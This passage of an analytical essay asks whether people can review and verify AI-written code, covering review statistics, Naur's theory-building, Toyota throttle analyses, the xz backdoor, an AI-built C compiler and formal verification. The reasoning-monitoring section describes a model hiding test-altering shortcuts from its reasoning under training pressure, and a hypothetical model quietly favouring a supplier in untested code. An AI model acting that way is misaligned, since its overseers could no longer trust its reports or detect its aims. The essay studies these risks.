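Measured review rates also depend on how researchers average their data. Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed pull requests with detectable AI use less often than others, by a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. In an invented example, one developer submits 900 changes and colleagues review 30% of them, while ten others submit ten changes each and colleagues review 80% of those. Colleagues review only 35% of all the changes, but the average developer's review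 rate is about 75%. The 35% figure is the better guide to how much code goes unchecked, and the 75% figure to how a typical developer works.

The result for bulk submitters also depends on which projects are included. These are 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automated tools. In the full set of projects, people reviewed less than 30% of these accounts' changes by the end of the study. Among projects active throughout the study, the typical figure was 40%. Some of the apparent decline therefore came from a change in which projects were in the data.

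A review rate also counts a single click the same as a day of careful reading. In the AI projects, the share of ordinary changes that received a review held steady, while the number of comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Longer changes could explain part of that fall. If changes double in length and a reviewer still leaves two comments on each, she leaves half as many comments per line, and each line gets less of her attention. Better code would also attract fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, so some of the changes they counted as human-written probably contained AI-written code.

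Chen and Stratton found the opposite trend at the 655 firms they studied, where comments per change rose by more than a third and the changes grew only slightly. Firms can give paid reviewers more time for the work, while volunteers on public projects have to find it themselves. More changes can also get a review while each reviewer becomes less careful. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes and commented less over time.

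At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers produced about 38% of all review entries and about half of all comments. Someone who counted these together with the human ones could have concluded that the company was checking its code more thoroughly than before.

### Output and review at the leading AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. In May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

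Anthropic warns that the number of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it directly affects how long review takes. If reading one engineer's code took half an hour a day in 2024, it would take four hours now at the same speed, which is the whole daily allowance in the staffing example. Few colleagues have time to spare, since nearly every engineer's output has grown.

The companies also publish figures on how much people steer the work. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic also reports that, over a year, its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, even on the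 hardest tasks. OpenAI publishes similar figures on how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths.

The rate of intervention could be falling because the model is making fewer mistakes or because people have stopped reading the code. Anthropic's other data support the first explanation, since Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged the success. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the figures do not distinguish engineers who understand the code from those who only look at the results and ask for another attempt. None of the three companies publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what they approve.

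Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He also wrote that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models do. These are one person's impressions and may not apply to the teams that maintain critical systems.

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. The company expects that engineers will eventually stop writing code and only review it, and warns that human review will then limit the pace of AI development if people cannot keep up. One employee described days when everything works and days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and when they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

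## Whether experts can reconstruct the purpose of a large program

Even if a company had enough reviewers to read every line of a program, they might not know what it is for. When people say that reviewers must understand a program's intent, they may mean what the person who requested it wanted, why it was built as it was (its design rationale), or what the whole program is for (its strategic intent).

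In the library program, the librarian can say that she wanted late fees. The reason the fee stops at ten dollars is part of the design rationale, and only whoever chose that limit could give it, if there was one. The program's overall purpose might be to get books back on the shelves or to raise money, and most of its functions would look the same either way.

### Naur's argument that documents are not enough

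The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important knowledge about a program could not be written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that this knowledge, held in the programmers' heads, is the main product of programming, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called it a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can match each part of the code to something in the world, give reasons for each part, and see how to change the program when the world changes.

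Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group set out to extend for a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that did not use facilities the documentation described at length. The additions would have worked, but they would have ruined the design's simplicity. Members of the first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without this advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it useless.

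Naur's explanation is that a programmer who adds something new has to judge which existing part it most resembles. He believed that nobody can state the criteria for such a judgment, just as nobody can state them for recognising a face or a tune. He therefore thought newcomers had to learn this judgment by working with people who already have it, as with learning a musical instrument. Naur called a program "dead" once its team breaks up, even if it still runs. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

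Naur's argument supports a weaker conclusion than that phrase. He also wrote that a new team's theory may differ from the original one, which implies that the team can form a theory of some kind. That would be enough for many reviewers. Someone checking whether a compiler translates programs correctly needs an accurate account of what it does, even if its authors had a different one in mind. The original theory matters more to someone who has to change the program for years. Naur's evidence also consists of only two cases, which he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. In the other case, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories, the producer's programmers could easily solve problems that customers could not solve with the documentation.

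Code written by an agent poses a further problem if Naur is right that people learn a program's theory from its builders. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog posts and forum threads. Programmers in these sources often complain that nobody formed the intent behind an agent's code, so there is nobody to ask. Reviewers have to reconstruct the intent before they can check the code against it. The paper proposes that this makes review slower, less effective even when the reviewer tries hard, and less appealing. These are hypotheses based on what programmers write about their work, and nobody has yet measured these effects.

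A reviewer can ask the model why it made a choice, but in a new session the model may have no record of its earlier reasons. It then has to infer them from the same code the reviewer is reading.

### Plain code that fits several purposes

Suppose a company's purchasing program ranks suppliers with this function:

```python
def score(supplier):
    return 0.7 * supplier.punctuality + 0.3 * supplier.price
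```

Both values run from 0 to 1, and a higher price value means a cheaper supplier. Supplier X is punctual but expensive, with 0.95 for punctuality and 0.50 for price. Supplier Y is often late but cheap, with 0.70 for punctuality and 0.95 for price.

| Weights for punctuality and price | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.775 | X |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.825 | Y |

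X wins whenever the weight on punctuality is above about 0.64, so the choice of 0.7 decides who gets the contract. The function is simple enough for a beginner to follow, but even an expert can't tell from it why the weight is 0.7. The company may be a hospital that chose a high weight because it once ran out of bandages. An analyst may have chosen the weights that best matched the buyers' past decisions. The AI may have copied them from a textbook example. Or someone who wanted X to win may have tried different weights until it did. Each of these would produce the same line of code, and a comment such as "punctuality matters most" would fit any of them.

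To tell these histories apart, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the function, such as the original request or a record of when the weight last changed and which suppliers were bidding at the time. She may not need to know the history, because the head of purchasing can decide that 0.7 is a sensible weight without knowing where it came from. The origin becomes important when circumstances change. If the hospital builds a larger storeroom, late deliveries matter less, so a weight based on past shortages should fall, but a weight copied from a textbook was never based on the hospital's storage space.

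### Choices spread over many files

The difficulty grows when several files affect the result. Suppose one file gives every supplier with fewer than 20 past deliveries a punctuality of 0.60, because there is too little data to calculate it. Another lowers the price value of new suppliers by 0.10 to allow for the cost of opening an account. Three people review the code, one for each of these files and one for the scoring function, and each finds their part reasonable.

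A new supplier, Z, then applies. It is punctual and cheap, and its true values of 0.90 and 0.90 would give it a score of 0.90, ahead of X and Y. The program uses 0.60 and 0.80 instead, which gives Z a score of 0.66 and puts it last. Z can't improve its position, because it needs 20 deliveries to get a real punctuality figure and can't make deliveries without contracts.

A reviewer can discover this effect by entering invented newcomers and seeing where they rank, but she won't learn from this whether anyone wanted to keep newcomers out. Suppose she then finds ten separate choices that all favour existing suppliers. If each choice had been independent and equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour existing suppliers only once in 1,024 times. A common cause is therefore likely, but it need not be a plan. An AI system that learned from the company's past purchases would pick up the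 buyers' preference for firms they already knew, and could apply it in all ten choices.

For verification, what a program does often matters more than why it does it. If the company decides that newcomers deserve a fair chance, it can send the program back without knowing why it disadvantages them, just as a reviewer can reject `explore` without settling the Collatz conjecture. Thinking of the right test is the hard part. A reviewer who tried only suppliers with long records would never see the problem, and she has no reason to test for a strategic aim that nobody suspects.

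### Two examinations of Toyota's throttle software

In 2010 the US road safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronic throttle in Toyota cars could make them speed up when the driver didn't want them to. The investigators knew the software's purpose, which was to read the position of the accelerator pedal and open the throttle to match. They had to find out whether it could ever do anything else.

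NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) lists 33 technical team members, about eight of them specialists in software or computer science. The Los Angeles Times, in *NASA report likely to show no significant electronic defects in Toyota vehicles*, put the staff at 30 full-time and part-time engineers and said the report arrived six months after its original deadline. The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010 and concentrated on one model, the 2005 Camry. According to a NASA appendix, the code was readable C with comments in Japanese. The team searched it with several automatic analysers, used software that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model, and built working simulations of the main throttle functions.

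The investigators also had contact with the program's builders, which Naur considered essential. They held four scheduled meetings a day with Toyota's engineers and submitted more than 100 formal requests. Toyota flew in specialists, most of whom stayed for a week or two. The team asked most questions several times to make sure it had understood the answers.

After examining more than 280,000 lines, the team found no way for the software to open the throttle wide without the driver's input. But it wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". The U.S. Department of Transportation announced a stronger conclusion, quoting the transportation secretary as saying that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause.

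Michael Barr, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Toyota, disagreed. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the court, reports that he and three other engineers had access to the code for about 18 months and built on NASA's work. The Camry's software runs 24 tasks at once. According to Barr, one of them calculates the throttle position and contains all five fail-safe modes that NASA described. If corrupted memory stops that task, the throttle can stay open while those safeguards stop working. In a vehicle test, a car with this task stopped accelerated for 30 seconds before any safeguard acted.

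Barr says that some of what NASA believed about the system was wrong:

| Question | What NASA believed | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Does the main processor's memory correct its own errors? | Yes | No |
| How much of one limited working area of memory can the program fill? | 41% | 94% |
| Does every critical value have a backup copy? | Yes | No, and the target throttle angle is one that lacks it |

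NASA also never received the code for a separate chip that monitors the main processor. Toyota did not have that code either, because a supplier had written it.

Barr was presenting in court for one side, so his assessment was not neutral. He also said he could not be completely certain which defect caused the crash, because restarting the car erases the evidence. The two examinations therefore don't establish what caused any particular accident. But if Barr is right about what NASA believed, they show that knowing a program's purpose and being able to consult its builders may not be enough to verify it. Two of the errors in the table came from information NASA had been given, and nobody could have learned from the C code alone what kind of memory the processor had.

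The extra time seems to have helped Barr's team. Eight software specialists working full time for four months would have spent less than three person-years on the code, while his team could have spent up to six. At the rate in the earlier staffing example, one person could read 280,000 lines once in about a quarter of those six years, although Barr's team also examined other models and the monitoring chip.

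### How the xz backdoor came to light

Someone can also contribute to a program for a purpose that its other developers would never accept. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer, was measuring a computer's performance and wanted it to be as idle as possible. Commenting in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), he recalled noticing that the program for remote logins was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on attempts that failed immediately. He traced the activity to part of xz, a widely used tool for compressing files, and remembered an odd warning about memory from his automatic tests a few weeks earlier. On 29 March, Freund (2024) announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had planted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers, in xz.

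Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events. An attacker using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless change in October 2021 and published the first compromised version on 24 February 2024. Freund reported it privately on 28 March, 33 days after its release and 29 months after the attacker's first contribution.

Many of the early changes seem fine even in retrospect. An honest volunteer could have written them, so nobody could have inferred the attacker's purpose from them. Freund discovered it through a side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Nobody can tell from this one case how long such a purpose usually stays hidden, because undiscovered cases aren't recorded.

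### An outsider reads an AI-written compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a compiler for the language C that 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost alone, in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections. Carlini chose the goal and a few features of the design and left the details to the copies. No copy directed the others, and he imposed no process for managing high-level goals.

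In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) reviewed the compiler 13 days after its announcement. Lattner created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang and has spent much of his career on such programs. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed. A summary of the review, *The Claude C compiler* (2026), describes the project as showing an AI system "maintaining coherence across an entire engineering system".

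So one expert could assess the design of 100,000 lines of AI-written code in less than two weeks, but the case was favourable. Lattner knew what the program was for before he opened it, and compiler engineers favour highly legible, structured designs, according to the summary. An expert who knows what each layer of a compiler usually does can read from the top down and look for departures from that pattern. An expert reading a million-line program with an unfamiliar purpose would have less to guide them. Assessing a design also takes far less work than verifying every line, and Carlini, who used to test companies' security by breaking into their products, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

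The compiler is also an unplanned test of Naur's argument. Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones, so the agent had to revive the program, in Naur's terms, using only the code, the tests and the notes left by earlier agents. The agents did this nearly 2,000 times and kept making progress, which counts against the claim that revival is impossible, at least for a program with a conventional design.

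Some of the agents' problems look like the ones Naur described. Agents often wrote code for something the program could already do, so Carlini assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. Towards the end, new features and repairs frequently broke parts that had worked. This could be because the agents making the changes did not understand the design, or simply because of the limits of that model, which newer models have surpassed.

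Naur's advice to discard old code and start again has also become easier to follow. If a company can get a new compiler written in two weeks, it loses less when nobody remembers the reasons behind the old one. But it still has to know what the new program should do. If the 0.7 in the purchasing program reflects a real shortage at the hospital and nobody wrote that down, a new program may well use a different weight.

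### What experts have learned from other AI systems

A reader may also fail to grasp a program's rationale because the ideas in it are new. Research on chess suggests that people can learn at least some ideas that an AI system has discovered. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones. They kept those that were uncommon in human games and that a less advanced version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

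The researchers then gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these patterns. The players first solved some positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally attempted new positions. All four improved, although nobody had explained the ideas to them in words. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. A more important limitation for the present question is that the researchers dropped whatever the weaker network could not learn. This left the ideas that people were most likely to grasp, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond human players.

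Two later systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, write programs that people can read. In both, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer rates each version, and the model builds on the best ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch worked on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with the previous best of 496.

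Mathematicians also read a program that FunSearch had written for a closely related problem and noticed a symmetry in its solution that they had not known about. Nobody had put the symmetry there deliberately, and the mathematicians found it from the code alone. They built it into later searches and got better results.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that wrote a rule of a few lines for choosing which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. The rule compares the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use with the share of its free memory, and favours machines where the two are similar. This avoids leaving machines with plenty of one resource and none of the other. The rule frees an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because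 they could understand, predict and debug it.

These programs were small. FunSearch typically changed 10 to 20 lines, and AlphaEvolve up to a few hundred. The researchers had written the scorer, so the programs' purpose was explicit. The experts only had to work out why the code succeeded, and sometimes there may be no reason beyond the score. If a system like this had produced the 0.7 in the purchasing program, the full explanation might be that 0.7 scored higher than the other weights it had tried.

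### Whether written reasoning supplies the missing purpose

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning might contain explanations missing from the code. If an agent writes that a weight of 0.7 came from a textbook, a reviewer can look up the textbook, or remove it from the agent's materials and see whether the weight changes. The descriptions that agents attach to their changes are less useful for this. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which agents described what they had changed more than why.

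But a model can leave out the facts that a reviewer most needs, and training can make this more likely. Suppose a company penalises a model for taking shortcuts, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes, and also for mentioning them in its written reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. Either way, a reviewer who relies on the reasoning sees fewer mentions of shortcuts and concludes that the model is behaving better.

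A model can leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without deciding to hide them, because training that penalises mentions of shortcuts favours reasoning that omits them. The company could preserve more of the evidence by not penalising what the model writes in its reasoning, but the model might still leave some shortcuts unmentioned. An intention stated in the reasoning is therefore worth checking, but reasoning that mentions no bad intention is only weak evidence that the code is harmless.

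The reasoning may also be too long to read. Carlini's agents generated 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. If 100 tokens make about 75 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 7,000 hours to read them all. Reading the compiler itself would take 500 hours at 200 lines an hour. Much of the output was code, commands and abandoned attempts. A reviewer could search it for a particular decision, but she would have to know which decision to look for.

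### "No expert could" and "nobody had the time"

Some people make the strong claim that no expert could work out the strategic intent of a very large AI-written program, even in a familiar language. They may have different obstacles in mind. The experts may lack time, or the ideas may be too difficult for them however long they study. Or the code may not contain the answer, as with the weight of 0.7, in which case neither time nor ability will help.

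None of the cases above shows that a program was too difficult for experts. Barr's team had more time than NASA's and reported more defects. The grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's moves, and Lattner could judge the design of the compiler. But they don't refute the strong claim either, because the experts always knew what the program was for. A proper test would give experts a very large AI-written program whose purpose the researchers knew and kept secret. If the experts' answers kept improving as they got more time, lack of time was the main obstacle. If the answers stopped improving while still wrong, the researchers could give them the original request and the project's records. Improvement would then suggest that the code had lacked the necessary facts, and continued failure would be evidence that the program was too hard.

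Bodkin and colleagues think that AI systems will produce too much work for people to oversee long before they produce work that experts can't understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who says that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of a model read another's output. Roon also says that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Human ability can't have changed much since then, so this account fits a shortage of time, but it is one person's description of one company.

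Either obstacle means that a company is about to release a program nobody understands, but the two call for different remedies. If time is the problem, the company can slow down, hire more people, have the agents write less code, or require developers to show that they understand it. If the ideas are too difficult, more readers won't help, and the company needs simpler designs or tools like the ones that extracted AlphaZero's ideas. If the facts are missing, it has to record requests and decisions as people and agents make them. An author who wanted to hide a program's purpose could also obfuscate the code, but reviewers can refuse code that looks obfuscated.

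### Whether an AI system has a strategic intent to find

Carlini's compiler gives reason to doubt that an AI system has a strategic intent for experts to find. Each Claude agent usually picked the next most obvious problem, worked on it and stopped. Carlini set a clear aim for the compiler as a whole, and the tests and the conventions of compiler design kept the agents working toward it. An expert who looked for a further plan of Claude's might find patterns and give them a meaning they don't have.

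In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can reasonably treat a system as having beliefs and aims when doing so helps us predict its behaviour well. By this standard, it is useful to say that a chess program wants to win, because it helps us predict moves that we could not easily work out from the program's code. Saying that the purchasing program wants to keep newcomers out helps the reviewer predict little beyond what they already know from reading the three functions.

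Further evidence could change that. Suppose the same model wrote purchasing programs for 50 companies, and all of them favoured supplier X, even when a company had asked for the lowest price. Suppose also that the code favouring X was different each time and was mainly in places that the company's tests did not cover. If the model was aiming to help X, that would explain all 50 programs and predict what the next one would do. A habit from the training data might explain why the model favours X, but it would not so easily explain why the favouritism appears mainly in untested code. Each company's reviewers would see only one program with an unremarkable weight or default value, so someone would have to compare the programs to notice the pattern.

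## Tests and proofs that spare people from reading the code

A company with too few reviewers can check what a program does instead of reading its code. Tests check the program on inputs that someone chooses, while a proof can cover every input. Either way, someone first has to state what the program should do.

### What a passing test establishes

A passing test shows that a program gave the expected result for one input. A test that calls `add_item(1)` and expects `[1]` will pass, because the shared list doesn't affect the result until the second call.

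In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that every result must obey, and software generates many inputs to find one that breaks the rule. For the holiday function that Braz and colleagues used, the rule could be that an employee never pays a negative amount. A generator that tries positive and negative numbers would almost immediately find the missing check, which only 14 of 66 reviewers noticed. But the tester has to think of the rule, and if she tells the generator to produce only sensible numbers of days, it will never try a negative one.

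Random tests also let a tester roughly estimate how often a program fails. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *N* random tests is (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 0.3% and *N* is 1,000, this chance is about 5%. A tester who sees 1,000 passes can therefore be fairly confident that the program fails on fewer than three in every 1,000 inputs of the kind she generated. But these tests don't protect against a backdoor that opens for a single password.

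If a program has a trusted older version, testers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, so nobody has to work out the right answers by hand. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method to check an automatic translation of Rust programs into Lean, a language for writing proofs. The Rust and Lean versions of 105 programs gave the same output in all 19,555 cases. The comparison can't reveal faults that both versions share, or differences that no tested input triggers.

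### When one model writes the code and the tests

Suppose an agent misreads the librarian's request and writes code that charges 25 cents instead of a dollar for a book four days late. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably check for 25 cents too. The tests pass, but this shows only that the code matches the agent's reading of the request.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often programs fail after passing checks of this kind. In their system, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a formal specification for each programming problem, then code, then a proof that the code met the specification. The system released a program only if the proof held and the program passed the examples in the problem description. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the released programs failed further tests that the model had not seen. Wrong specifications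 are a likely cause, though the researchers caution that they may not explain every failure.

In an earlier draft of the system, one specification required only that the result be zero or more. The code just returned zero, which met the specification but was wrong.

Having someone else write the tests helps, but the maintainers in METR's study would still have rejected many solutions that passed such tests.

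### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification begins with a specification in a precise language. For `late_fee`, the specification might include the requirement that the fee is always between zero and ten dollars. The proof has two cases. If the book is at most three days late, the function returns zero. Otherwise, it returns the smaller of ten dollars and 25 cents per day, so the fee is above zero and at most ten dollars.

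A machine checker would reject this argument as incomplete. Python stops with an error when it multiplies 0.25 by a whole number of more than 309 digits, so the specification needs a limit on the number of days. The author must also prove that `record` finishes without an error. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the proof concerns only one program.

Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how often they will run. One program that Serbanuta and colleagues verified reverses the digits of a number by repeatedly moving its last digit to the end of the result:

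| Digits left | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here, the invariant is that reversing the remaining digits and adding them to the end of the result gives the right answer. Before the first pass, that answer is the reverse of 123. Each pass moves one digit without changing the final answer, so once no digits remain, the result must be the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote the roughly 150-line proof in about two minutes.

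The checker then confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People don't have to read the proof or trust its author, but they have to trust the checker. In Lean, a small central program called the kernel does the final check. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it with other software.

Checkers can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help, that exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers fixed it within an hour of receiving a report, according to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the fault could let someone "prove" any statement. A second checker, nanoda, did not have the same fault, but Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit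 different faults in both. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more such faults, which its developers had found by using AI to attack the kernel. A model trained on a checker's verdicts would earn the same reward for exploiting such a fault as for a real proof.

### What it took to verify seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. Such a kernel controls which programs can use the computer's memory and devices. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions. The group wrote a 200,000-line proof to verify 7,500 lines of the C. The project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new tools.

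*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) corrects a common account of how much work the proof took. People wrote 165,000 lines of it by hand, software generated the rest, and verifying the kernel itself took 11 person-years. At that rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 1,300 person-years, while one person could read them once in about five years.

Even that estimate could be too low, because earlier research cited in the post found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the specification. A program with a specification 100 times as long as seL4's, which has about 4,900 lines, would need 10,000 times as much proof, or 1.65 billion lines. If programmers could divide the program into 100 independent parts, they would need only about 16.5 million lines, but they can't always do this. In seL4, for example, nearly everything is connected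 to everything else.

*seL4* states that the proof also assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code work correctly. If NASA had verified the Camry's throttle software, it might have assumed that the main memory corrected its own errors, which Barr says was false.

Researchers can remove some of these assumptions with further proofs. CompCert is a C compiler with its own proof of correctness. A study cited by the seL4 project tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, the study had found none of the middle-stage faults that it found in every other compiler tested. This is good evidence that proofs remove faults that ordinary development leaves behind.

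### How far AI has cut the cost of proof

In May 2026, proof still looked like the main obstacle for AI systems. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 problems from programming competitions and gave ten models one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 did best overall.

| Task | Problems solved by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Write the code from a description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from a description | 57.2% |
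| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from a description | 6.8% |

By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove that the code met its specification for every problem in the collection. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, or roughly five cents per line of code.

Part of the improvement came from letting the model try again after an error. With up to ten rounds of correction, GPT-5.5 had already reached 48.5% on a sample of 200 problems. Under a similar limit, Opus 5.5 solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, so a better model also seems to have helped a lot. Opus 5.5 may have seen some of those proofs, which had been public since May, but the proofs in the main run were in Lean, and no Lean versions existed to copy.

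The competition problems are short, with a median of 33 lines of code, and they don't depend on each other as the parts of a million-line program do. Experts had also already checked their specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues at the company Asymptotic have also used their system on software for the Solana blockchain since June. They don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' programs, which need new specifications.

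Older results on code less suited to verification were weaker. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) used earlier models to generate C functions for verification, and a checker accepted only 31.4% of them. The effort needed for proofs is falling quickly, but nobody has yet shown that AI can verify a large, closely connected program with little effort.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

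As proofs get cheaper, more depends on the specification. Suppose a company asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. In formal terms, every number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. This function meets the specification:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has no neighbouring numbers, so none are out of order. A checker would accept a proof of this, and it would be right to do so. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* works through a similar example by adding one requirement at a time:

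| What the specification requires | A wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | Returns 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | Turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] |
| It is in order and contains every number exactly as often as the input does | None |

The last version completely determines the output. Its reader no longer needs to know how the function sorts, but has to notice if a requirement is missing.

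AI systems can leave out the requirements. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's method with Opus 4.7, using Dafny, a language with a built-in checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs placed no formal requirement on the result. For these, the checker confirmed little more than that the program was properly formed and would finish. The original method was not designed to prove more, but a manager who saw only "99.1% verified" could easily misunderstand the figure.

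A specification can completely describe a program's output and still omit other important requirements. *AxDafny* (2026) reports on a system that verified programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. Only six of those programs passed the competition's own tests. Forty-four were too slow and two used too much memory, and their specifications hadn't ruled out either problem. Similarly, the sorting specification doesn't forbid a function from sending a copy of the list to someone else.

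Full specifications may also save less reading than people expect. The specification of seL4 is more than half as long as its code, and the typical problem in VeriContest has 26 lines of specification for 33 lines of code. At seL4's ratio, a million-line program would need about 576,000 lines of specification. At 200 lines an hour, the specification would take about 2,900 hours to read and the code would take 5,000. The saving grows if agents often rewrite the code, because people can reuse a specification that still describes what they want. A narrower requirement, such as never opening borrowers' files, can be short even for a large program.

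### How well people judge specifications

Many researchers have assumed that people can easily understand formal specifications. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for a robot's movements. They had to decide whether every route that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no route could follow the rules.

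Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve the results, which suggests that the notation was not the main difficulty. Participants were right more often than not about valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning route. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

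Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, had people work through examples to help them check specifications. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. They scored 66% and 67%, against 62% for people who just answered, and the differences were not significant. The overall average was 65%. Guessing would have scored 50%, because there were only two possible answers, so the higher score than in the earlier result may not mean that people did better.

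Most participants in both studies were members of the public, and engineers who know their own system would probably do better. But experts also miss gaps. Xie and colleagues turned most of VeriContest's expert-reviewed specifications into programs and fed them deliberately wrong answers, which revealed that 60 specifications were incomplete. One, for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions. The programmers Kaufman and Murali studied also tended to accept conditions that were nearly right.

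Testing a specification with outputs known to be wrong is an easy way to find some of these gaps. People can also judge examples instead of formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that shows people possible behaviours and asks whether each is acceptable. Each answer eliminates the candidate formulas that are inconsistent with it. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining formulas, 20 answers would reduce a million to one. But a single wrong answer could eliminate the right formula, and the method can't find a requirement that none of the formulas contains.

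### What machine-checked mathematics shows

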